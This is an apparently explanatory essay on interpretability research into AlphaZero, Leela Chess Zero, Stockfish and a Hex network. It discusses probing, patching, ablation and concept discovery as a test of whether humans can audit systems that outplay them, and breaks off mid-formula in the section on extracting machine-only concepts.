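# Interpretability of superhuman game-playing networks as a test of auditing beyond human skill

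## The programs, the tools and what an audit would have to establish

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match, and for many years no human has been a serious opponent for the best chess programs. Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge that people had written into it. AlphaZero, which the Google laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its chess knowledge is stored in a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Interpretability researchers examine the inside of such networks to try to work out what they compute.

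Board games suit this research because their rules are short, people have developed theory about them over centuries, and a long computer search can usually determine the best move. The programs also outplay the people who study them, so researchers can test what an inspector can learn by looking inside a program that plays better than the inspector does. An audit is an inspection meant to establish what a system represents, what drives its choices and where it will fail. Some of what a chess network represents may have no human name, and an inspector would struggle to search for an idea that no player has had.

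### How AlphaZero and Leela work

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a chess position, the network's policy head assigns a probability to every legal move, and its value head estimates how the game will end. The two outputs share almost all of their computation and separate only in the network's last layers.

The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), runs outside the network and calls it repeatedly. Each round, or simulation, starts from the current position and follows moves that earlier rounds have explored, favouring those the policy network gives a high probability and those that have turned out well so far. When the round reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the procedure uses that estimate to update the average for every move that led there. The search visits good moves more and more often, and after some hundreds of rounds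 the program normally plays the most visited move.

Training uses the same loop. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a run that began with random parameters. The program played itself, with 800 simulations for each move, and the training procedure kept the latest million positions. It adjusted the network in a million small steps, bringing the policy network's probabilities closer to the moves the search preferred and the value head's estimates closer to the actual results. Every 1,000 steps, a newer network took over the self-play. The search plays slightly better than the network alone, so the network always has better moves to imitate, and training pushes it to produce in one pass what the search needed 800 simulations to find.

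Leela Chess Zero (Leela, or Lc0) is a volunteer project that publicly rebuilt AlphaZero, and anyone can download its networks. Leela trains on the same kinds of targets as AlphaZero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's policy network learns from the search's visit counts and its value head from the game's final result.

The two programs use different types of network. AlphaZero's is convolutional, which means that at each step every square combines its own information with that of its neighbours. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) points out the drawback for chess, where a bishop on a1 can attack h8. Information about the piece on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1. Leela's early networks had the same design and often missed ideas that involved distant squares. Its newer ones are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Language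 models split text into pieces called tokens, and Leela's transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Every layer contains attention heads, and each head sets a weight for every pair of squares that determines how much information one square takes from the other, so information can cross the whole board in a single step.

This design also makes the network easier to inspect. The numbers that a network computes for a given position are its activations, and the activations of one layer form a vector. AlphaZero has 16,384 activations at the end of each of its 20 layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each layer holds 768 activations for each square, about 49,000 in total. Researchers can ask what the network stores on h4 at layer 10, or which head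 carries information from h4 to g6. The final score of a move depends only on the vectors of the squares where the piece starts and lands.

### Strength with and without search

Most interpretability studies examine the network and leave the search aside, so it matters which of the two makes the program superhuman. McGrath and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's superhuman level to the network together with MCTS. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured the effect of removing the search. They entered three versions of each program in a tournament. The first played the move with the highest probability, the second evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the move that looked worst for the opponent, and the third used MCTS with 400 simulations. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, ran a similar tournament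 for newer Leela networks without search. Both groups set their rating scale by fixing the same reference network at 2299.

| Network | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela T82 | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela, older convolutional network | 2096 | 2168 | – | Monroe and colleagues |
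| Leela, 191-million-parameter transformer | 2374 | 2466 | – | Monroe and colleagues |

These are Elo ratings, so only the differences between them are meaningful. Search adds 566 Elo points to Leela T82's policy network and 693 to AlphaZero's. Under the usual Elo formula, a player with a 566-point advantage scores about 96% of the available game points. Engines in competition run far more than 400 simulations. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a separate list, with its own scale, that rated Leela with search at 3444 and Stockfish, usually the strongest engine, at 3652 on 19 April 2026.

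It is harder to say how the bare network compares with people. Jenner and colleagues write that their network reaches a rating over 2600 on Lichess, a free chess server, with one pass per position. Their appendix adds that the rating belongs to a public bot running a slightly smaller Leela network, and that theirs is probably somewhat stronger. They place the bot clearly below the best humans and far above most amateurs. Lichess ratings also differ from official ones. New players on the server start at 1500 under a system called Glicko-2, and Lichess warns against comparing its ratings directly with those of other servers or federations. It acknowledges that its ratings can often be higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation. A Lichess rating of 2600 therefore does not prove grandmaster strength, even though FIDE requires only 2500 on its own scale for that title.

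Even within Lichess, a network's rating depends heavily on its opponents. The reference network of Ruoss and colleagues, a transformer trained to imitate Stockfish's evaluations, earned a rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against bots. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* offers possible reasons. Humans resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network a chance to spoil a win; the two groups seldom meet, so their ratings may have drifted apart; and bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more harshly. The same paper lists Leela T82, playing from its policy alone, at 2224 against bots. It describes T82 as convolutional, whereas Jenner and colleagues, who worked with a T82 network, describe a transformer in detail. Jenner and colleagues are very likely right, since T82 rates nearly 200 points above Leela's older convolutional network in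 the table.

Current Leela networks do better. The 191-million-parameter transformer rates 75 points above the reference network when it plays from its policy alone and 167 points above it when it plays from its values. Judging by the reference network's results against humans, that would be grandmaster level in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also describes BT4, a Leela transformer of that size, as grandmaster-level, but its evidence from games against humans is a 5–0 score over a single player rated above 2100, which a much weaker program could also achieve. None of these figures comes from a match with elite grandmasters at a slow time control. Blitz also favors a network that makes one pass per position, because more time would help a human opponent but not the network.

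So the network that researchers examine is often weaker than the best humans, and in AlphaZero's case it is considerably weaker than the program that made headlines. It still plays far better than most of the people who examine it. For an audit, the gap between the network and its examiners matters more than the gap between the program and the world champion, at least until the examiners bring in grandmasters.

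A rating is also an average over many positions. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, show a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its advantage as decisive, and its evaluation stayed close to winning for more than 100 moves. One of their networks, without search, gave a probability of 92.8% to the only move that draws and put the chance of a draw at 76.3%. The example shows that a bare network can represent something that a much stronger engine misses, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens, because Monroe and Chalmers chose the position to make a point.

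### Four tools for looking inside

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues give the simple example of the bishop pair, a quantity that is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. For such a yes-or-no concept, they record the activations **z** of one layer over many positions and fit the formula σ(**w**·**z** + *b*), where **w** holds one weight per activation, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the formula also works on positions not used in the fitting, the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to read off. The weights **w** define a direction in activation space, and a direction that represents a concept is called a concept vector. McGrath and colleagues train the same kind of probe on the raw input, to see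 what the network's computation adds, and on random numbers, to check that the probe cannot fit just anything. They say the method's main limitation is that it finds correlations, so it can detect information about the bishop pair that the network doesn't use.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. Suppose that White wins by moving a knight to g6. The researcher makes a second version of the position with one small change, perhaps an extra pawn, that spoils the move. The researcher runs the network on both versions, then runs it on the original again while replacing the activations of one square at one layer with those from the spoiled version. If the probability of knight to g6 falls sharply, the choice depended on information held in that square's activations at that layer. If the two positions differ too much, nearly every activation changes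 and the test can't isolate the information that matters.

Researchers report such effects in log odds. The log odds of a move with probability *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), so a move at 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. In the look-ahead experiments of Jenner and colleagues, one type of patch lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size from 50% gives log odds of −1.88, odds of e^−1.88 ≈ 0.153 and a probability of 0.153/1.153, or about 13%. The same drop takes a move from 90% to about 58% and from 99% to about 94%. A given drop in log odds may therefore change the network's choice in one position but not in another.

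Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher sets a component's output, or one of its weights, to zero and looks at what changes. Many of Leela's attention heads link squares according to how one type of piece moves, and a "knight head" links squares a knight's move apart. If zeroing a knight head makes Leela give a winning knight fork a much lower probability, the head presumably helped to find the move. Because almost any damage can make a network play worse, Jenner and colleagues compare their ablations with similar damage elsewhere, for example in heads that follow a different piece.

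The logit lens reads a middle layer as if it were the last. Every layer of Leela's transformer outputs vectors of the same size, so a researcher can feed those from layer 8 straight into the part that computes logits, the raw move scores that the network turns into probabilities, and see which move scores highest. In a position where a queen sacrifice forces mate, the lens might show an ordinary capture at layer 8 and the sacrifice only at layer 15. The network wasn't trained to make its middle layers readable this way, so an odd result may come from the lens rather than the network.

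### What the inspector knows and what the machine knows

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) represent human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets, H and M. The overlap, M ∩ H, is shared knowledge, H − M is known only to humans, and M − H is known only to the machine. A machine-only concept is an idea in M − H that the network represents and uses. They argue that most interpretability research looks only at the overlap and tries to fit all of M into it.

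McGrath and colleagues had good reason to start with the overlap between AlphaZero's representations and human concepts. They reasoned that if there were none, further study would be unlikely to be useful. Their probes found many human concepts in the network. That is encouraging, but a search that uses human concepts can find only those concepts, so the size of M − H stays unknown however well the search goes.

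The picture simplifies in three ways that matter for an audit. First, a machine can be superhuman without any machine-only concepts. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge, and knowledge that humans lack. They count the second and third together as superhuman knowledge. An inspector would find no new concepts in a program that only applies familiar ideas faster and more accurately. Second, no one person knows everything in H. It includes what grandmasters know, and an interpretability researcher who plays at club level has only part of it. Something can look alien to the researcher and be routine to a professional, which is one reason to bring strong players into an audit. Third, neither set separates what a network represents, which probes test, from what it uses, which patching tests.

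Four questions make it possible to compare one study with another:

1. What did the researchers know in advance? A probe needs a concept that someone has already defined, and a puzzle needs a known solution. The more of the answer they held beforehand, the less the study says about auditing beyond human skill.
2. What did they find? A direction in activation space, a route between two squares and a new plan that a grandmaster can learn are very different findings.
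3. Did they show that it drives play? This takes an intervention such as patching or ablation, with a suitable comparison.
4. How much did they leave unexplained? The share of a network's computation or behaviour that an explanation accounts for is its coverage, and an audit with low coverage can miss whatever lies in the rest.

The remaining aim of an audit is to establish where the system will fail, which sometimes doesn't require examining its internals. For example, the reference network of Ruoss and colleagues receives the current position but not the earlier ones, so it cannot detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a player to claim a draw. Anyone who knows the input format can predict this failure. Failures that arise from what the network has learned are harder to predict.

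The Leela team found an attention head in BT4 that seems to mark which of the opponent's pieces can move to a given square. In one position it links f6 to a black knight on d4, although a knight cannot make that move. The team suspects that the head picks out squares from which some piece could reach f6, then accepts any piece on them whose type can get there from somewhere on the board. In this position, d4 is on a diagonal with f6, and another black knight could move to f6. Spotting the error required knowing only how the pieces move, so a beginner could have done it even though the network plays at roughly grandmaster strength. But the team reports no test of whether the error ever changes a move, and the finding concerns one head out of 480.

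## Human chess concepts found inside AlphaZero

Before 2021, researchers had found human concepts in several neural networks, such as units in an image classifier that respond to snow or mountain tops. Those networks had learned from material that people made, and none outperformed people at its task. McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero because it learned without human games and outperforms people at chess. Any human chess concepts in its activations must therefore have come from self-play. The team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

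### Turning chess ideas into numbers

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number, so a computer can label hundreds of thousands of positions automatically. They took 93 functions from Stockfish 8, an engine released in 2016. Its programmers wrote its evaluation by hand as a set of scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and similar features. Many of these scores have separate versions for each side, for the difference between the sides, and for the middlegame and the endgame. The team chose this old version because Sadler and Regan's book *Game Changer* (2019) had already compared it with AlphaZero.

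The team wrote another 116 functions themselves, mostly for narrower features. One checks whether an unpinned knight attacks two more valuable pieces, another counts isolated pawns, and a third checks whether the opponent could checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Functions like these only approximate what players mean by these concepts. Stockfish 8's king-safety score adds up attackers, sheltering pawns and other countable features, and the team acknowledges that no grandmaster's assessment of a position would be equivalent to Stockfish's.

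The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a large archive of human chess. The team removed duplicates and drew 100,000 positions for training each probe, 30,000 for tuning it and 30,000 for testing it. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left fewer positions for rare concepts, but always at least 50,363 for training.

A probe with 16,384 activations to choose from can easily pick up accidental patterns, so the team made it pay for every activation it used. For each concept, each layer and each saved stage of training, they looked for the weights **w** and the constant *b* that minimise

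(1/*N*) Σₙ (**w**·**z**ₙ + *b* − *c*ₙ)² + λ (Σᵢ |*w*ᵢ| + |*b*|)

Here *N* is the number of training positions, **z**ₙ holds the layer's activations for position *n*, and *c*ₙ is the concept's value there. The first term is the average squared error. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, scaled by λ. Minimizing the sum sets most weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small fraction of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, the squashing function σ is applied to **w**·**z**ₙ + *b*, and the rest stays the same.

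The team scored numerical concepts by *r*², the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts on the test positions. A probe that always predicts the average gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. At 0.75, the typical error is half the concept's standard deviation. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing gets 0, so a score of 0.75 means 87.5% of answers were correct.

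A network can't add information about a position, since everything it computes comes from the input. It can only make information easier to read, as decrypting an image does. The comparison with the raw board therefore matters, and McGrath and colleagues point out in the 2022 PNAS version of their paper that their plots contain another useful baseline, the network at training step 0. Its parameters are still random at that point, so probing it shows how much accuracy rises just because the board is represented by more numbers. For many concepts both baselines were low. Probes trained on random targets scored zero everywhere.

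### What the probes recovered

| Concept | What the function measures | Result in the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8's evaluation of the whole position | *r*² above 0.75 after 10 layers |
| Queen capture | Whether a player can take the opposing queen | High accuracy, which builds up over the early layers |
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could mate at once if given the turn | Accuracy rises through the whole network |
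| Threats | Stockfish 8's combined score for attacks on pieces | Fairly low accuracy, which peaks early and then drops |
| Imbalance | Stockfish 8's comparison of piece combinations, such as a bishop pair against bishop and knight | Peaks early, and a probe can't recover it from the last layer |
| Bishop-coloured pawns | Number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a lone bishop | Low accuracy even at its peak |

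The total score is the most impressive entry because it combines all of Stockfish 8's other terms. Probes for it scored poorly until about 16,000 training steps, passed 0.75 by 64,000 and levelled off at 128,000. Scores for many other concepts began to climb at around 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training. AlphaZero's openings changed in the same period. The combined probability of the four most popular replies to 1.e4 started at 20%, the level expected by chance for four of twenty moves, and rose to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. Probes of a second training run produced matching plots.

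Because a mate threat depends on the opponent's next move, McGrath and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the network had learned to look at least one move ahead. Training encourages this, since the policy network has to imitate a search that examines upcoming moves. In 2022 they wrote more cautiously that the network arguably encodes some one-step planning. This caution seems right, because the probe shows only that the network represents a mating move, and look-ahead would also require the network to use that representation when choosing its own move.

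In well-trained networks, probes for threats, imbalance and the difference in material do well in early layers and much worse in later ones. Either the network uses the information and then discards it, or it recodes the information in a form that a linear formula can't read. McGrath and colleagues could not tell which, but they concluded that researchers who examine only a network's last layer may miss important intermediate steps.

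Low scores are also hard to interpret because the sparsity penalty can keep the probe from finding a concept that the network represents. Suppose the network has 64 activations, one for each square, and each is active when an enemy queen on that square can be captured. Together they represent the concept fully. But the penalty discourages the probe from reading all 64, so it may read only the squares where queens can most often be captured and miss the rest. The team suspects that this partly explains why a disproportionate number of the low-scoring concepts involve pawns. There are more pawns on the board than any other piece, so a formula about pawns needs more weights. The probe for simple material shows the same effect. It could read each side's piece total from any layer, even before training, but it couldn't read the difference between the two totals until the network had trained. The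 difference between two linear formulas is also linear, so the information was available all along, and the penalty must have kept the probe from using it.

In most plots, accuracy stops rising at around layer 10 of 20. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select moves or compute features that their 209 functions don't describe, and say that understanding those layers will require new methods. The team therefore learned little about what half the network adds, despite using an unusually long list of human concepts.

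### Learning from the probe's errors

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for the total score, at layer 10 of the fully trained network, made its largest errors. These were the worst 0.05%, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

Their explanation is based on a difference in how the two engines search. Stockfish 8's evaluation function doesn't need to account for a queen about to be captured in the middle of an exchange, because the engine's search automatically continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through and rely on the network's estimate, so the network has to account for the coming capture. The probe was trained to reproduce Stockfish's score from AlphaZero's activations, and where those activations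 reflected the capture, its output moved away from Stockfish's score and towards the result of the capture.

The team can't have selected a lucky example from many, because this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried, and they didn't adjust the cut-off. Still, the analysis covers only a dozen positions on one side of the error plot. A stronger test would compare how often Black's queen can be captured in positions where the probe does well, and change whether the capture is possible while keeping the rest of the position as similar as possible.

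The study's most useful idea for auditing may be to fit a human measure and look at where it fails. The researchers used this method to find positions where AlphaZero's network accounts for something that Stockfish's evaluation leaves out, although they had no function for detecting such positions. They could explain the failures at a glance because every player is familiar with a hanging queen. The method would also turn up errors caused by an idea unknown to humans, but nobody could be sure of recognising what those errors had in common.

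### How much of AlphaZero's evaluation human concepts explain

An accurate probe shows that a layer contains a concept, but not how much else the layer contains. If AlphaZero stored Stockfish's total score perfectly along one direction of activation space, the probe would have an *r*² of 1 even if the other 16,383 dimensions held nothing a player could name. To measure how much the human concepts cover, one has to predict the network's output from them.

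McGrath and colleagues did this for the value head. They fitted the formula

*v̂* = tanh(**w**·**c** + *b*)

where **c** lists the values of several human concepts in a position, *v̂* approximates AlphaZero's estimate of the outcome, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. They minimised the average absolute error over 100,000 positions. In the first experiment **c** held only the differences in numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps the weights came close to the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

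The second experiment used six Stockfish scores: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. McGrath and colleagues report that the weights for material and space first differed significantly from zero at 2,000 training steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000 onwards, about when probes began to find many of the same concepts inside the network. Imbalance ended with a weight near zero, which fits the probing result that linear probes could no longer read it from the last layer.

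These weights look sensible, but they don't measure how much of AlphaZero's evaluation the six concepts explain. That depends on how closely *v̂* matches the value head on new positions, and neither version of the paper gives a figure for this in its main text. If the concepts explained only half of the variation in AlphaZero's estimates, material would still receive a large weight and king safety would still emerge later, so the published graph could look much the same as if they explained nearly all of it. Even a poor fit would not prove that the unexplained part involved concepts unknown to human players. The formula adds the concepts together, whereas players let them depend on each other, for example by worrying less about an exposed king once the queens are gone.

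Kramnik's part of the study checks the order in which AlphaZero learned concepts, using its games rather than its activations. Before seeing the quantitative results, he looked at games between successive versions of the network. He judged that the version at 16,000 training steps had a crude grasp of material and that the version at 32,000, which beat it in all 100 games, had a solid one. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw the main improvement in king safety. His assessment agrees with the regression weights and concerns actual play, although one expert's reading of games is hard to score.

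Networks that learn similar concepts can still choose different moves. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs in the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two runs gave 93% and 89% to moving the knight to f6, and the other two gave 89% and 86% to advancing the a-pawn. The choice hardly affects the result, so the difference is not a failure by AlphaZero. But an inspector who knew only that two runs had learned the same concepts at the same time might be unable to predict which move either would play.

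### Looking without a list of concepts

The team also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no human concepts in advance. For a given position, each of the 64 squares has 256 non-negative activations. The method looks for 36 patterns, each made of 256 non-negative numbers, whose weighted sums come as close as possible to the activations of every square. It minimises ‖**Z** − **ΩF**‖², where **Z** contains the activations from 10,000 positions, the rows of **F** are the patterns and **Ω** holds the weights. A researcher can then draw each pattern's weights on a chessboard and try to work out what they mark.

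Some patterns are easy to interpret. One in the first layer marks diagonal moves of up to three squares, a limit expected this early in a convolutional network. One in the third layer appears to count the enemy pieces that can move to each square, much as the attention head in BT4 appears to mark those pieces. Another seems to highlight good moves for the player whose turn it is, including capturing an undefended queen.

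The factorisation gave McGrath and colleagues 36 patterns for each of 20 layers, or 720 in total, and they left most of those in the later layers unexplained. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number, that the network may stop storing information about a square at that square's own place in the layer, or that the patterns may be too complicated to understand without their components. The interpretations they did offer hold in a majority of the positions they displayed, but they did not test them formally. The probes also had no concepts for the later layers, so neither method explained those layers well.

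Labelling single activations is also unreliable, because a label that fits in the first layer can be wrong by the last. The team followed one activation that corresponds to the square e4 through all 20 layers and measured which pieces tended to be present when it was high. High activation coincided with an enemy bishop in the centre in the first layer, an enemy pawn on e4 in later layers, and finally a knight on c3 that attacks e4.

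### What a successful probe proves

A probe finds correlations, so it may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Testing on new positions doesn't help if the two also occur together there. Changing one while leaving the other alone would separate them, but chess often makes that impossible. For example, if a queen is pinned to its king and under attack, moving the queen away prevents its capture but also puts the king in check. An experimenter then can't tell which change the network responded to.

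Another option is to alter the activations themselves, but the team worried that the altered activations might be unlike anything the network normally produces, so that its later layers would compute nonsense. Jenner and colleagues later ran experiments of this kind on Leela. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* instead takes the move probabilities implied by each layer of a chess network and uses the same Stockfish 8 functions to calculate how those moves would change each concept on average. If the moves a layer favours tend to increase mobility, for instance, then mobility is at least correlated with the layer's move probabilities. This measurement is closer to behaviour, but a move can increase mobility without the network having chosen it for that reason.

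The choice of positions also limits the findings. Using the same human games throughout made it possible to compare stages of training, since any change in accuracy had to come from the network. But the probes were therefore fitted to the kinds of position that humans reach. AlphaZero's own games may reach different positions, where two features that nearly always occur together in human chess may occur separately. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) suggests that this concern is real. It finds that accuracy in recognising human concepts in a chess-playing transformer drops significantly in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places and so makes memorised openings useless. The paper takes this as a sign that the network's grasp of the concepts is shallow. The drop could also mean that a probe's weights, fitted on ordinary positions,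 no longer suit unfamiliar ones.

The same paper finds up to 85% accuracy in early layers and lower accuracy in deeper ones, which it describes as drifting towards alien representations. This description goes further than the evidence from AlphaZero allows, because accuracy would fall in the same way if the network had recoded a familiar concept nonlinearly instead of replacing it with an alien one.

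All 209 functions came from people, and better probes would not change that. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the later journal version of the paper by Schut and colleagues, similarly objects that experts who study AlphaZero's games for new patterns view the machine through what humans already know. Schut and colleagues went on to search for concepts absent from human games.

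### Hex: comparing representation with use

While the chess study was under way, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a network uses the concepts it represents, in the simpler game of Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. There are no captures or draws, and with perfect play the first player, Black, always wins. The paper studied an eight-layer network trained by the AlphaZero method on a 9×9 board. Other programs can play that board perfectly, which gives researchers an absolute standard that chess lacks. With a 64-node search, the network won 92.2% of its games as Black against such a program, so it lost about 8% of the games it could have won.

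The researchers chose nine concepts from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, in which two stones of the same colour share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one cell, the player can take the other, so the opponent cannot stop the stones from connecting. Seven of the concepts help a player to connect or to block. The other two, dead and captured cells, are places where a player should not move. A stone of either colour on a dead cell cannot affect the result.

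For each concept, the team generated 2,500 boards instead of taking them from games. They placed the pattern on an empty board and added random enemy stones. For negative examples, they scattered the pattern's stones. As a stricter control than random targets, they moved every cell to a random new location, using the same rearrangement for every board, and trained a second probe on the network's activations for these scrambled boards. The scrambled boards contain the same information but make no sense as Hex. If the second probe can still detect the bridge, it has learned to compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. The team therefore counted only the difference in accuracy between the two probes.

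They then built 100 test boards for each concept. In the bridge test, White plays into one of the two cells, and Black must answer in the other or lose. By the end of training, the program could win with all seven positive concepts. It did worse with dead and captured cells, which it had to avoid for the rest of the game. In 25% of these tests, it made a move that could not affect the result. The probes for these two concepts were also less accurate.

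An auditor who took the wasted moves as signs of misunderstanding would expect losses that do not follow. Training rewarded the program for winning, not for winning quickly, so once every move wins, nothing in its training favors the useful ones. When the team continued one endgame 100 times, the program took longer than necessary in 49 games. Lovering and colleagues therefore made each positive test a position where the program loses unless it responds correctly.

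Performance on the behavioural tests also improved before results from probes of the network's representations did. It started to rise about halfway through training, with the search ahead of the bare policy network. Lovering and colleagues interpret this to mean that the search discovers a concept first and the network then learns it by imitating the search. The timing depends on how they define a first improvement, which is a 5% rise over the baseline on two quite different measures. But if they are right, an audit of the network alone can miss something that the complete program already does well, at least during training.

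In the Hex network, patterns were clearest in the last layers when they decided the game immediately, and in the middle layers when they were only useful for later. Lovering and colleagues see a similar arrangement in AlphaZero's chess network, where check is clearest in high layers and imbalance in low ones.

Their study doesn't connect the probe results to the behavioral tests. The probes show that the network contains a concept and the tests show that the program can act on it, but the team didn't check whether the program errs on the boards where the probe fails, and they didn't alter any activations. In every test for a positive concept, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain. The network could pass all of these tests with a general rule for blocking such chains, although its different scores on different concepts suggest that the particular pattern matters as well.

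### Stockfish: measuring what a concept is worth

Stockfish, unlike AlphaZero, allows a comparison of hand-written and learned evaluations within the same engine. Since version 12 it has used a small neural network to evaluate positions, and for some time it also kept its older hand-written evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) could therefore compare the two in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. The network was 80 Elo points stronger than the hand-written evaluation when it first appeared.

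They modelled each evaluation as a weighted sum of human concepts and calculated each concept's Shapley value, its average contribution when added to every possible combination of the others. The sum matches the hand-written evaluation exactly, since the programmers built it by adding those concepts, but it only approximates the network, so its usefulness there depends on how closely it reproduces the network's output. Compared with the hand-written evaluation, the network puts more emphasis on dynamic features, treats king safety differently and detects certain threats without searching. The last finding resembles the errors in the AlphaZero study, where a learned network also took account of threats that Stockfish's hand-written function left to the search.

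A year later the same two researchers tested probing itself. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* they trained versions of Stockfish's network, each with one concept missing from its training data. For the concept "only one side has a queen", they left out every position where that was the case. They then had the engines play to see how much strength each had lost, which measured the concept's importance without relying on a probe. The concepts ranged from ones that players consider essential, such as the advantage of the bishop pair, to one that the researchers invented to be useless, having exactly five pawns on dark squares.

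They compared these results with three types of probe, each trained on up to a million positions: a linear formula, a small neural network and a set of decision trees. They concluded that a linear probe's accuracy is a somewhat unreliable sign of importance, though it is commonly used as one. In his thesis, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, Pálsson (2024) describes accuracy and importance as only moderately correlated. They recommend more complex probes, but a powerful probe may learn to compute the concept from activations that don't represent it, a drawback that McGrath and colleagues had cited in favour of linear ones.

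Withholding data removes more than the target concept, since a network trained without positions containing a lone queen also misses anything else it could have learned from them. Pálsson and Björnsson checked for unintended damage by examining how the altered networks valued each piece. Their method also requires someone to think of each concept and then retrain the network for it. An inspector who could not retrain a finished superhuman program could measure the probe's accuracy but not the loss in playing strength, and so could not tell which of the detected concepts the program's playing strength depends on.

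## Extracting AlphaZero concepts that human games lack

Schut and colleagues took their examples from AlphaZero's own choices to avoid relying on concepts that people had already thought of. When the program's search ranks one line of play above another, there is presumably a reason, and they looked for a direction in the network's activations that could represent it. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing superfluous. Four grandmasters later tried to learn the concepts that passed the team's filters.

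*unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a short LessWrong post, relates the method to earlier work on language models by Burns and colleagues (2022), who contrasted pairs of inputs and found directions that correlate with truth. The post also cites Collin Burns's argument that such methods should scale to superhuman systems. They need no human labels, which nobody could provide for a concept that only the machine has.

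### From a disagreement to a pair of lines

The method starts with two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. Schut and colleagues went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where the two policy networks prefer different moves. Two such strong versions probably differ in knowledge learned late in training, which the researchers expected to be complex. Some of these disagreements could still be trivial, like the one between AlphaZero's training runs over the Ruy Lopez.

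AlphaZero then searches from each of these positions. The search produces a preferred line, the sequence of moves it rates best for both sides, and many inferior lines, which it visited less often or rated lower.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the 2025 journal version, gives the example of a position where White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack with a rook capture on h5. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the immediate pressure on the king and gives Black time to improve the position, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The preferred line here begins with the queen move, and an inferior line might begin with the capture.

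The team considers three explanations for such a preference. The preferred line may increase something, such as piece activity. It may avoid something, such as losing a piece. Or the two lines may be equally good and the choice arbitrary. To exclude arbitrary choices, they discard pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, which should also remove most trivial disagreements between the two versions.

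Besides inferior lines that diverge at the first move, the team used lines that follow the preferred one for a while and then leave it, as long as enough moves remain after the split. They hoped the extra comparisons would reduce noise and make it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts.

### Finding the sparsest vector

The network evaluates every position in these lines, and the researchers record its activations at one layer. Write **z**⁺ₜ for the activations *t* moves into the preferred line, and **z**⁻ₜ,ⱼ for those *t* moves into the inferior line that branches off at move *j*. The concept vector **v** solves this problem:

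minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v**·**z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all *t* ≤ *T* and *j* ≤ *T* − 5

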